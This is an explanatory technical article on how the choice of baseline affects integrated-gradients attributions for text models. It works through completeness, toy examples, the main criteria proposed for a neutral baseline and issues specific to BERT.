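# Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients on text

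## How integrated gradients works on text and where the baseline enters

Integrated gradients explains one output of a neural network in terms of its input. It gives each part of the input a signed score, and the scores add up to a definite total. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed the method and applied it to image classifiers, a question classifier, a translation system and a network that predicts the activity of molecules. On text, the parts are words or pieces of words. The scores can show that a model relies on the wrong words. In the question classifier, for example, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

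Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when people blame an event on a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. Integrated gradients makes this comparison explicit by comparing the input with a baseline, a second input that stands for missing information. The usual baseline for a photograph is an all-black image, but no input is as clearly empty for a sentence. Candidates include a row of zeros, a row of padding tokens and the average of all the words in the vocabulary, and these can lead to different rankings of the same words.

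### Tokens, gradients and saturation

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for the open-source attribution library Captum, the word "empower" becomes two tokens, "em" and "power". The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its token embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, because all its later steps are arithmetic on vectors.

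The model produces many numbers, and we have to choose one of them, $F$, to explain. In a sentiment classifier, $F$ may be the probability of the label "positive" or its logit, the raw score from which the model computes that probability. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) treat this choice as a separate setting and run every gradient method with both probabilities and logits.

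An embedding consists of real numbers, so we can change one coordinate slightly and measure how fast $F$ changes. That rate is a partial derivative, and the partial derivatives for all the coordinates form the gradient. In a linear model, the obvious measure of a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value. Gradient times input extends this idea to neural networks. It multiplies a token's embedding by the gradient at the actual input, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products, which gives the dot product of the two vectors. This takes one backward pass and needs no chosen baseline.

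Gradients at the input can understate a feature's importance because of saturation. A network's output often climbs steeply and then levels off, and on the level part the gradient is close to zero however much the output depends on the feature. Sundararajan and colleagues give a minimal example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 0, although $x$ alone accounts for the whole rise. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) plots the same shape for a real image classifier. As a picture fades in from the baseline, the output for the correct class rises steeply at first and then barely changes.

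Saturation is also the standard argument for using integrated gradients on text. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to pick the tokens for steering a language model, lists saturation among the faults of plain gradients and reports that integrated gradients gave the most reliable attributions. The methods disagree in practice. Bastings and colleagues give an example with one film-review sentence and one classifier built on BERT, an early language model from Google. The token "eastwood" scores highest in the sentence by size of gradient, lowest by gradient times input, and in the middle by integrated gradients.

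### The formula

Integrated gradients collects gradients along a whole route to the input. Let $x$ be the list of all coordinates of all token embeddings in the text, and let $x'$ be the baseline, a list of the same shape. The attribution of coordinate $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the model's input moves along a straight line from the baseline to the text's embeddings. All positions move together, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ every token is halfway between its baseline vector and its own embedding. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the factor in front is the coordinate's change from baseline to input. In the saturated example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2 and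 the change is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the full increase in the output. With a baseline of 1, the slope would be 0 along the whole line and the score would be 0.

No one can evaluate the integral exactly for a large network, so software replaces it with a sum over $m$ points. It also has to get from coordinates to tokens. In the usual treatment, which Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, spell out, a word's score is the sum of the attributions of its embedding dimensions. Both steps fit into one line. For the token at position $t$, with embedding $x_t$ and baseline vector $x'_t$,

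$$s_t = (x_t - x'_t)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_t} F\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

A Stanford course handout gives the steps of the computation in the order a program performs them. The program lists the fractions $k/m$, builds the interpolated inputs, computes a gradient at each, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline.

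*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) collapses the dimensions by taking the length of each token's attribution vector instead of its sum. A token with attributions of +3 and −3 in two dimensions then scores about 4.2, whereas the sum gives 0. Lengths are never negative and do not add up to the change in output, so a ranking based on them is not comparable with one based on sums.

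*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) names two settings on which the method depends, the number of steps and the baseline. With enough steps, the sum converges on the integral, so there is a right answer to approach. There is no such answer for the choice of baseline, because each baseline defines a different integral.

### Completeness

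The scores have a fixed total, and the proof takes three lines. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))$ be the output at a point on the line. At the ends, $g(0) = F(x')$, the baseline output, and $g(1) = F(x)$. As $\alpha$ grows, coordinate $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so the chain rule gives

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

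Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into $F(x) - F(x')$ and the right side into the sum of the attributions:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

This property is called completeness. The derivation also explains the factor $x_i - x'_i$. As Sturmfels and colleagues point out, it is the derivative of the path with respect to $\alpha$, though it can look like an arbitrary weight.

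Completeness lets us read the scores as shares of a total effect. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that write by filling in masked positions over many rounds. Its baseline masks the prompt, so the scores divide the effect of inserting the prompt among its tokens. Tokens with positive scores drive the model toward the target, while those with negative scores suppress the target.

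The completeness equation holds for any baseline, so a calculation can satisfy it perfectly even when the baseline makes no sense. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the equation also holds for curved paths between the baseline and the text, but they prefer the straight line because only that path gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role in the function and have equal values in both the text and the baseline.

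Completeness provides a check on the arithmetic. The computed attributions should sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, and any gap is the approximation error. If it is too large, one increases the number of steps $m$. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for their translation system because it was highly nonlinear. Sanyal and Ren use the same 5% threshold.

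### Three baselines, three rankings

The baseline $x'$ enters these equations in three ways. It determines the distance $x_i - x'_i$ for each coordinate, the points at which the method takes gradients, and, through the model's output at $x'$, the total attribution divided among the tokens. A toy model small enough to work through by hand separates these effects.

Suppose a text has two tokens, each with an embedding of a single number, and the model multiplies them: $f = x_1 x_2$. The input is $(2, 1)$, so the output is 2. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$. On the line from a baseline $(b_1, b_2)$, the second coordinate moves evenly from $b_2$ to $x_2$, which makes its average $(x_2 + b_2)/2$. The first coordinate averages $(x_1 + b_1)/2$ in the same way. The scores are therefore

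$$s_1 = \frac{(x_1 - b_1)(x_2 + b_2)}{2}, \qquad s_2 = \frac{(x_2 - b_2)(x_1 + b_1)}{2}.$$

| Baseline | Baseline output | Total to share | Score of token 1 | Score of token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a baseline of $(0,0)$, the two tokens receive equal attribution. With $(1,1)$, token 1 receives all of it, and with $(-1,-1)$, token 2 does. The model and the text are the same in every row, the integrals are exact, and completeness holds each time.

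In the last row, token 1 covers a distance of 3, more than in either of the other rows, but still scores 0. The gradient with respect to token 1 equals the value of token 2, which rises from −1 to +1 along the path, so the gradient averages zero. Distance alone therefore does not determine a score. The baseline output doesn't either, since it is 1 for both $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, yet these baselines rank the tokens in opposite orders. Many authors recommend a baseline output of exactly zero, but even that does not determine how the total is split between the tokens. The baselines $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ all have an output of zero, and they give scores of $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$.

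In those last figures, changing only the second coordinate of the baseline from 0 to 1 doubles the score of token 1. A token's score depends on its neighbours' baseline vectors as well as its own because all positions move from baseline to input at the same time.

The toy model also shows why a number of steps that works for one baseline may fail for another. With $m = 20$ in the sum given earlier, baseline $(0,0)$ yields scores of 1.05 and 1.05, an approximation error of 5%. Baseline $(-1,-1)$ yields 0.15 and 1.15, which add up to 1.3 where completeness requires 1. Reducing that error to 5% takes 120 steps. With $m = 1$ and a baseline of zero, the sum contains only the gradient at the input, so the formula reduces to gradient times input. In the toy model, this gives $(2, 2)$, twice the correct total.

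### The same effects in real models

Intermediate points are a bigger worry in a language model than in the toy example because the model was not trained on them. For example, the point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and a padding token is not the embedding of any word. Sanyal and Ren measured how far such points lie from the nearest word embedding. They also built a variant of integrated gradients whose path bends toward word embeddings, which reduced this distance in all nine combinations of model and dataset they tested.

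Liu and colleagues give an example of how the unfamiliar points can affect scores. They ran integrated gradients with a zero baseline and 20 steps on a small Llama model, using a sentence in which they expected the word "Columbia" to account for the prediction "liberal". The method instead gave most of the weight to the earliest tokens. The step-by-step gradients showed why: those near the baseline were very large and concentrated on the first positions, so they dominated the average. This is only one example, and the expectation about "Columbia" rests on the researchers' own reading of the sentence. The step-by-step gradients are firmer evidence because they show that the high scores came from the part of the path near the baseline.

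The total of the attributions also depends on the baseline. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports a model's outputs for inputs made only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens. At a length of 1, the outputs were nearly equal, 1.36 and 1.40. At a length of 100, they were 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding. If the model's output for some 100-token text were 3, the attributions would sum to 2.93 with the mask baseline and 1.88 with the padding baseline. A token score of 0.5 would then be about a sixth of the total with masks and more than a quarter with padding. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats the baseline as part of the definition of what an attribution measures, which is the change in output on the way from that baseline.

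### Baseline blindness

In the second row of the table, token 2 scores 0 because its value in the text, 1, is also its value in the baseline. The factor $x_2 - b_2$ is therefore zero, and so is the attribution, whatever the gradient. But token 2 does matter to the model, since setting it to 0 would change the output from 2 to 0. Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value, even if the model depends on that feature, a problem called baseline blindness.

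Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal, the model predicts high risk, but integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives blood sugar an attribution of exactly 0. The all-zero vector was meant to represent missing information, but a blood sugar level of 0 is a measurement that indicates danger. In images, a black baseline likewise gives black pixels zero attribution, even where they make up the object.

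This blindness to features that match the baseline is partly deliberate, as the same article acknowledges, because a feature that really is missing should score zero. It becomes a problem when the baseline value carries meaning. On text, exact matches are rare with an all-zero baseline, since ordinary words do not have all-zero embeddings. But a token always matches if the analyst leaves it unchanged in the baseline. A placeholder token (a vocabulary entry such as padding or mask that stands for no particular word) also matches if it occurs in the text and the baseline consists of the same placeholder. Averaging over several baselines makes it less likely that a token matches all of them, but the analyst then has to choose which baselines to use.

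### What a baseline for text has to specify

"A padding baseline" or "a zero baseline" sounds like a complete description. It leaves several decisions open.

The subtraction $x_t - x'_t$ requires a vector at every position, so the baseline must be as long as the text. Captum provides a helper that repeats one reference token, most commonly padding, to match the number of tokens in the text. A 10-token text and a 100-token text therefore have different baselines even when both are built the same way, and the mask and padding figures above show how much the model's output on the baseline can change with length.

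BERT marks structure with a start token at the front of every input and a separator between segments and at the end. The model classifies a text from the start token and uses the separator to tell the parts of the input apart, as the tutorial *Large Language Models* explains. Captum keeps these tokens in the baseline. In its example, a question followed by a passage, 23 of the 26 tokens become padding and 3 stay. Sundararajan and colleagues did much the same in their translation system, where they zeroed every embedding except the start and end markers. Keeping the markers leaves the baseline in a format that the model can process, but each marker automatically gets a score of zero. An analyst who suspects that a model relies on its separator tokens has to replace them in the baseline.

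A baseline for BERT also requires a choice of positions, because BERT adds to each token embedding a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. For paired inputs, it adds a third that encodes the token's segment. The first computation in Captum's tutorial gives the text and baseline the same positions and segments, so only the words differ. A later computation sets every position number in the baseline to zero, and a comment in the code suggests a random shuffle as an alternative. Part of the change in output is then attributed to the position embeddings. For the model's prediction of where the answer ends, the position embedding of "kinds", the answer's last word, receives a much higher attribution than that of any other token. A companion Captum tutorial, which uses a related method to score units inside the network, changes only the word embeddings and keeps positions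 and segments the same.

The attention mask, a list that tells the model which positions to ignore, must also be set. It ordinarily hides padding from the model, but Captum's tutorial sets it to ignore nothing, so the padding tokens in the baseline take part in the computation. Two analysts who both report a padding baseline may therefore have started from different inputs, with different baseline outputs and different totals to divide among the tokens.

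## What would make a text input neutral

Integrated gradients has a precursor in economics, the Aumann–Shapley method, which divides the cost of a shared project among participants when that cost depends on how much each one demands. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients is the same calculation applied to a neural network, except that in the economic problem the starting point is always the zero vector. Zero clearly represents absence there, because a participant who demands nothing takes no part in the project.

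Game theory has this advantage generally. As *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains, a game has a value for every coalition, meaning every subset of the players, so each player is either in or out. A language model has no output for a subset of words. It needs a vector at every position, and an analyst who wants to leave a word out has to put something in its place. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, write the value of a set $S$ of present features as

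$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S}),$$

where the features in $S$ keep their actual values and all the others take their baseline values. The theorems about fair division hold for any $x'$, so they are no help in choosing it.

Researchers have proposed at least six criteria for choosing a baseline. Five describe an empty or uninformative input, while the sixth requires only an explicit comparison.

### A baseline output near zero

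Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's score is near zero, $F(x') \approx 0$. The attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$ by completeness, so if $F(x')$ is zero, they sum to $F(x)$ and one can report them without mentioning the baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* gives the same reason for keeping the baseline output as close to zero as possible.

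A baseline output of zero makes the scores easier to describe, but it doesn't make them more accurate. Suppose a baseline's output is 0.8. The function $G = F - 0.8$ has the same gradients as $F$ everywhere, and therefore the same attributions, but its output at the baseline is zero. Any baseline passes a check for zero output if we subtract its output from the function.

The check also depends on the choice of $F$. In the 2017 paper, $F$ takes values between 0 and 1, like a probability, and the standard example is an image classifier with many possible labels. People who work on text often explain logits or log-probabilities instead, and a value of zero there does not mean a probability of zero.

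| Output to explain | Meaning of a zero at the baseline |
|---|---|
| Probability of the target | The model rules the target out |
| The single logit of a binary classifier | The target has probability 0.5 |
| One of several softmax logits | Nothing by itself |
| Log-probability of the target | The model is certain of the target |
| Difference between two answers' logits | The two answers are equally likely |

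A binary classifier with a single logit $z$ computes the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is 0.5 at $z = 0$. The probability is near zero only when the logit is strongly negative; at −5 it is 0.7%. A sentiment classifier therefore gives a near-zero probability of "positive" to a text it firmly classes as negative, and a near-zero logit to a text on which it is undecided. Sundararajan and colleagues also describe the baseline as an input where the prediction is neutral, which conflicts with a near-zero probability when there are two classes.

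Many classifiers have one logit per class and turn them into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so no prediction changes. We therefore learn little from a single logit of zero. With two classes, a target whose logit is zero has a probability of 95% if the other logit is −3 and 5% if it is +3.

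The constant cancels if we explain the difference between two logits. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) does this with the logits for "Evaluation" and "Deployment", the two labels that models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family had to choose between for each prompt. The baseline was all zeros. The near-zero check has a definite meaning for this kind of output, because a difference of zero means the two answers are equally likely.

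The check is weakest for models that predict the next token from a large vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an even spread gives each token a probability of 0.001%. Suppose we want to explain why "The capital of France is" leads to "Paris". After the opening of a cake recipe, a will or a chess column, the probability of "Paris" is near zero, so all three pass the check even though they are full of content. If we explain the log-probability instead, all three fail, because the logarithm of 0.001% is about −11.5, which is far from zero.

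The original paper warns that someone can alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that the classifier's score for "elephant" is zero. The altered picture passes the check, but attributions computed from it can include artifacts of the alteration. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also require the baseline to "convey a complete absence of signal", which would exclude the microscope and the cake recipe. This requirement matters more than the score check, but it has no formula. For images, the paper suggests a black picture or noise. For text, it recommends the all-zero embedding, while conceding that this is not a valid input.

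### Baseline output and text length

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu) uses the near-zero rule to choose between the mask and padding tokens. It reports the outputs for all-mask and all-padding inputs at five lengths.

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

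They conclude that mask is the better baseline, because the model's output on it is almost zero for longer inputs. For a one-token text, the outputs on the two baselines are equally far from zero, and at 10 tokens the output on mask is still 0.48.

The table does not include the model's name. Some of the values exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities and are presumably logits. If the classifier has a single logit, 100 masks give a probability of 52% and 100 padding tokens give 75%, so mask is closer to undecided. But if it has two softmax logits, we could subtract 1.12 from both without changing any prediction. At 100 tokens, the output would then be 0 for padding and −1.05 for mask, and padding would be the better choice under the rule.

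No such subtraction can make either row constant, so the dependence on length needs another explanation, and the table cannot separate the several candidates. BERT adds a different vector at each position, so 100 masks enter the network as 100 different vectors. In a very short input, the start and end markers make up most of what the network processes. A classifier can also learn to use length as evidence if the long reviews in its training data were more often negative. A sequence of identical tokens then carries one piece of information, its length, which the analyst cannot remove because the baseline has to be as long as the text.

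This affects comparisons between texts. Suppose the model outputs 3 for both a 10-token review and a 25-token review. With mask baselines, the attributions sum to 2.52 for the shorter review and 2.95 for the longer one, only because the baselines have different outputs.

### A maximally uncertain prediction

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, describe the baseline as an input designed to produce a high-entropy prediction. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how evenly a prediction spreads probability over the possible answers, and it is highest when all answers are equally likely. On this view, the path from the baseline to the text leads from an uncertain prediction to a certain one, and the attributions show which words made the prediction certain. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*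 (2026) applies the same idea to search, where a neutral input is one to which the model assigns equal probabilities of being relevant and not relevant.

A model with no information about an input should predict the base rate rather than be maximally uncertain. In the dataset of Wikipedia comments that Liu and Avci used, 9.7% were toxic, so the best prediction for an unseen comment is a 9.7% probability of toxicity. That prediction has an entropy of 0.46 bits, compared with the maximum of 1 bit at 50%. A comment that a good classifier puts at 50% probably contains something suspicious, so it is a poor substitute for an empty comment. The problem is worse in search, where almost any random pair of query and document is a mismatch, and a pair scored at 50% has to match in part.

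Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, turns the criterion into a procedure for image classifiers. The baseline is the input with the most uncertain prediction,

$$x' = \arg\max_x\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x))\big),$$

and one finds it by gradient ascent, which means adjusting the input step by step in the direction that raises the entropy. Tan argues that most baselines are uninformative only to people. A black image looks empty to us, but it is highly informative to a network that sorts black images from white ones.

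Tan tested the idea on small artificial tables in which the relevant features were known. Integrated gradients came closest to the correct answer at nearly the same baseline values where the network's entropy peaked. Handwritten digits have no known correct answer, so Tan used the combined results of several explanation methods as the standard. For two networks, the best baseline almost coincided with the entropy peak. For two others, whose peaks lay away from zero, the best baselines shifted toward the peak but did not coincide with it. These results give the idea moderate support, because the combined results of explanation methods are a weak standard and the experiment varied only one number. To keep the search feasible, Tan gave every pixel of the baseline the same value, whereas a baseline for a 20-token text has thousands of coordinates that can vary independently.

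With that many coordinates, more than one input can meet the criterion. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) addresses this problem for Shapley values, a game-theoretic method that scores each feature by its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join. It calls a prediction $\alpha$ neutral if someone's decision depends on whether the model's output is above or below $\alpha$. For a moderator who deletes comments scored above 0.8, the neutral value is 0.8. This definition is more flexible than maximal entropy because $\alpha$ depends on how the model is used. But with two or more continuous features, infinitely many inputs can have the neutral output, and baselines with equal outputs can rank the features in opposite orders, as they did in the two-token multiplication model. The paper adds a fairness condition, meant to stop differences between the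 features' distributions from biasing the scores, and shows how to find a baseline for a single-layer network that meets both the neutrality and fairness conditions.

Gradient ascent on the input is also the standard way to build adversarial examples, so the microscope objection applies to a baseline found this way. *FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference point as a predicted distribution, which avoids the search for the right input. The analyst must still decide which distribution is neutral, and an even distribution has the same problem with base rates.

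### An input that the model learned to treat as missing

*Back to the Baseline* (2025), a study of image classifiers, supports Tan's point about people and networks. It argues that black or grey patches look empty to us but carry information for a network, because the network learned from a particular set of images. It concludes that the baseline should depend on the model. A row of full stops may likewise look empty to a reader but carry information for a language model.

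One response is to count an input as neutral if the model received it during training in place of withheld text and learned to predict well regardless. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* builds Steerling-8B around this idea. Steerling-8B belongs to a family of models that learn by restoring masked tokens. In the usual version of this training, each token is masked with a probability that can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so the model is trained on texts with one mask, many masks or nothing but masks. The mask comes to represent "no information at this position", and a baseline made of masks resembles the training data.

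Most chatbots are based on autoregressive models, which predict each token from the tokens before it and don't need a token that marks a gap, so the analyst has to use a token that has some other function. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for reasoning models, replaces the prompt tokens under study with the end-of-sequence token, which isn't neutral because it means that the text is over.

Even a suitable mask does not always remove the information a word carries. If we mask "France" in "the capital of France is Paris", a good model can still infer it from the other words. *Back to the Baseline* describes the same problem with images. A classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, and a removal method replaces the snow with a plausible reconstruction, which is more snow. The paper concludes that a baseline should not depend on the particular image. A text made entirely of masks meets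 that condition, except that its length still depends on the input.

The later training of a classifier built on BERT is also a problem, because it usually uses complete sentences and so doesn't push the output for a row of masks toward neutrality. This could explain the output of 0.48 for 10 masks.

### A vector equally far from every word

In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) argues for the mask token based on its embedding's distance from those of words. The embedding of an untrained padding token could happen to be close to some words and far from others. The mask token replaced random words during training, which makes it "ideally as close to one word as to any other". Sinha Roy and Kundu similarly call it equally unbiased for all words in the vocabulary.

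In general, no point is exactly the same distance from every word in the vocabulary. For $n$ words, such a point would have to satisfy $n - 1$ independent linear equations, but it has only as many coordinates as an embedding. The standard BERT model has about 30,000 tokens, and its embeddings have 768 coordinates. We could settle for roughly equal distances, but the mask is trained with an objective that rewards correct guesses of the hidden word and has no term for distance.

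Equal distance would not guarantee a neutral output. If "good" is at $(1, 0)$, "bad" is at $(-1, 0)$, and the model's logit is the sum of the two coordinates, then every point $(0, t)$ is equally far from both words and has a logit of $t$. At $t = 5$, the model assigns a 99% probability to the text being positive.

### A typical input

The remaining way to describe missing information is statistical. If we don't know a word, we don't assume that it is zero or a mask; we assume that it is one of the words that usually occur. Sturmfels and colleagues develop this view for images. The baseline becomes a distribution $D$, and the natural candidate for $D$ is the training data. The analyst draws many baselines from $D$ and averages the attributions, a procedure called expected gradients, and the scores sum to

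$$F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[F(x')\big].$$

The starting output is now the model's average output on ordinary texts, which solves the base-rate problem. But there may be no text that gets this average output, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) observes. If a sentiment classifier gives half of all reviews 0.98 and the other half 0.02, the average is 0.5, and the scores compare a review's output with one that never occurs.

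There is also no single distribution of typical inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) finds that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point and that the ways of representing absence are not interchangeable. On text, we could replace "Francisco" in "San Francisco" with a random word from the corpus, or with a word that plausibly follows "San". The first replacement is drawn from the marginal distribution and the second from the conditional distribution. Sarpong and Commey note that the two distributions agree only when the features are independent, which neighbouring words never are. Sampling from the conditional distribution will often put "Francisco" back, so the word gets a low score. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends the marginal distribution for explaining a model and the conditional one for explaining the whole system that includes the data.

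*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) looks for an objective test of baselines, using functions whose correct scores are supposed to be obvious. One function includes the term $-4.52\,x_8$. This term is zero for the input in question, so the paper takes zero as the correct score for $x_8$ and treats the large score produced by average baseline values as an error. But it is an error only if we have already decided that 0 means absent. If $x_8$ is usually 2, a value of 0 raises the output by about 9 compared with a typical case, and a large score is right.

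A toy classifier shows how much the five criteria can differ. Its logit for "positive" is the sum of one value per word: −4 for "awful", 0 for "film", 1 for "decent" and 3 for "superb". The mask token has a value of 0.5. In the corpus, 10% of the words are "awful", 40% "film", 20% "decent" and 30% "superb", so the average word value is 0.7. The input text is "decent film". Because the model is linear, each word's attribution is its value minus the baseline value.

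| Criterion | Baseline value at each position | Score of "decent" | Score of "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability near zero ("awful awful") | −4 | 5 | 4 |
| Maximal uncertainty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Token learned as missing | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Midway between the two most distant words | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Typical words, on average | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

"Film" counts toward the positive classification in two rows, counts against it in two and has no effect in one. In the last row, its attribution is larger in magnitude than that of "decent". If we apply the near-zero rule to the logit, we choose the second row instead of the first.

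### A stated contrast

The sixth criterion replaces the search for an empty input with a deliberate choice of baseline. *The Explanation Game* (2019) takes from cognitive psychology the idea that explanations are contrastive, meaning that someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else. The person who wants the explanation should therefore choose the reference deliberately. Attributions computed with a baseline $r$ answer the question "Why $F(x)$ rather than $F(r)$?", and the only requirement is that the analyst states $r$. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical processes, gives the same advice. Attributions from different baselines answer different questions and need not even correlate.

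In the toy classifier, "decent" scores −2 when we compare "decent film" with "superb film", because it is weaker praise than "superb". It scores +5 when we compare "decent film" with "awful film". These scores don't contradict each other, because each is relative to a different baseline. "Film" scores 0 both times only because it occurs in both texts. A contrast divides the difference between two prompts among the places where they differ. Because of this baseline blindness, we can't tell from a contrast whether the shared words matter.

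Enguehard's method computes attributions for each word separately, using the original sentence with only that word masked as the baseline. The word's attributions sum to the change in output between that baseline and the original sentence. The model therefore never has to process a text in which every word is partly masked. However, the scores for all the words no longer sum to the difference in output between the full text and an all-mask text. On film reviews with BERT and 50 steps, their sum missed that difference by 4.82, against 0.30 for ordinary integrated gradients. Redundant words can also receive scores that are too low. In "a superb, excellent film", masking either adjective alone may leave the classifier's output unchanged, so both score near zero although together they decide the result.

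Recent work extends contrasts from single words to whole prompts and to activations, the vectors that a model computes internally. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* holds the generated text fixed and integrates from a layer's activations with the prompt masked to its activations with the prompt present. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, include a version for pairs of prompts in a comparison of methods for finding the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. If $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ are the values of a component $H$ on the original prompt $b$ and the changed prompt $s$, its score is

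$$s_H = \big(h(b) - h(s)\big)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H}\bigg|_{x^{(i)}}, \qquad x^{(i)} = \tfrac{i}{m}\,b + \big(1 - \tfrac{i}{m}\big)\,s,$$

where $\ell$ is the logit of the answer that fits $b$ minus the logit of the answer that fits $s$. The prompts pose a precise question, but the answer can still be inaccurate. Arora and colleagues caution that gradient methods may approximate the effects of real interventions badly, and their own method, which learns the ranking by training, did better in the comparison.

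Subtracting one prompt from another requires them to line up token by token, and inserting a sentence breaks the alignment. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They gave two language models stories about moral conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the storyteller was in the wrong. For each model, they trained a small module to edit the activations from a first prompt so that the model's next-token predictions on a fixed response matched those it made with a second prompt. They then ran integrated gradients in 16 steps from no edit to the full edit. The baseline is the model's ordinary computation on the first prompt, so the method doesn't require choosing a neutral text.

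The highest scores often fell on indentation, line breaks, punctuation and the words of the question, all of which occur with or without the suggestion. This is possible because a shared token can have the same input embedding in both cases but different activations. Im and colleagues checked the scores by deleting individual edits. The median correlation between an edit's score and the effect of deleting it was 0.58 for a Gemma model and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 when they used the edit's size instead of its score. However, the edits for the DeepSeek model reproduced only 47.8% of the difference between the two prompts' predictions, so the attributions leave the rest of the suggestion's influence unexplained.

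A contrast also requires the analyst to know what to compare. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero baseline to find the "charles" fault in their question classifier. Someone who suspected the name could have swapped it for another and measured the change, but no one had a reason to suspect it. An auditor looking for unknown faults needs scores for all the words at once, so a rough stand-in for an empty text is more useful than a precise comparison with the wrong prompt.

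## The zero vector and what normalisation layers do to it

Sundararajan and colleagues justify their all-zero baseline for text by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes the zero vector the limiting case of an unimportant word. They report no measurements of vector lengths, but the reasoning suits the networks they used, a convolutional question classifier and a recurrent translation system. Both networks first multiply word vectors by weights. A word with vector $x$ contributes $w\cdot x$ to a unit with weights $w$, and the size of this contribution is at most $\|w\|\,\|x\|$, so the limit shrinks in proportion to the length of the word's vector.

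BERT and most current language models are transformers, in which an embedding's length is much less closely linked to its influence. Their normalisation layers rescale each token's vector to a standard size. If such a layer acts directly on a token's embedding, it gives the same output for a short vector and a long one that point the same way. The embedding's length is then a poor indicator of how much the rest of the network can use the word.

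Researchers began to doubt the zero vector soon after BERT appeared. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) applied integrated gradients to a large BERT model that answers questions about a passage. For a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, they could see no pattern in how the scores were spread over the text, and they speculated that the main reason was an unsuitable zero baseline. Their own method hides as many tokens as possible without changing the prediction and replaces each hidden token with a learned vector. They avoided zeros because multiplying by zero assumes that the zero vector carries no information.

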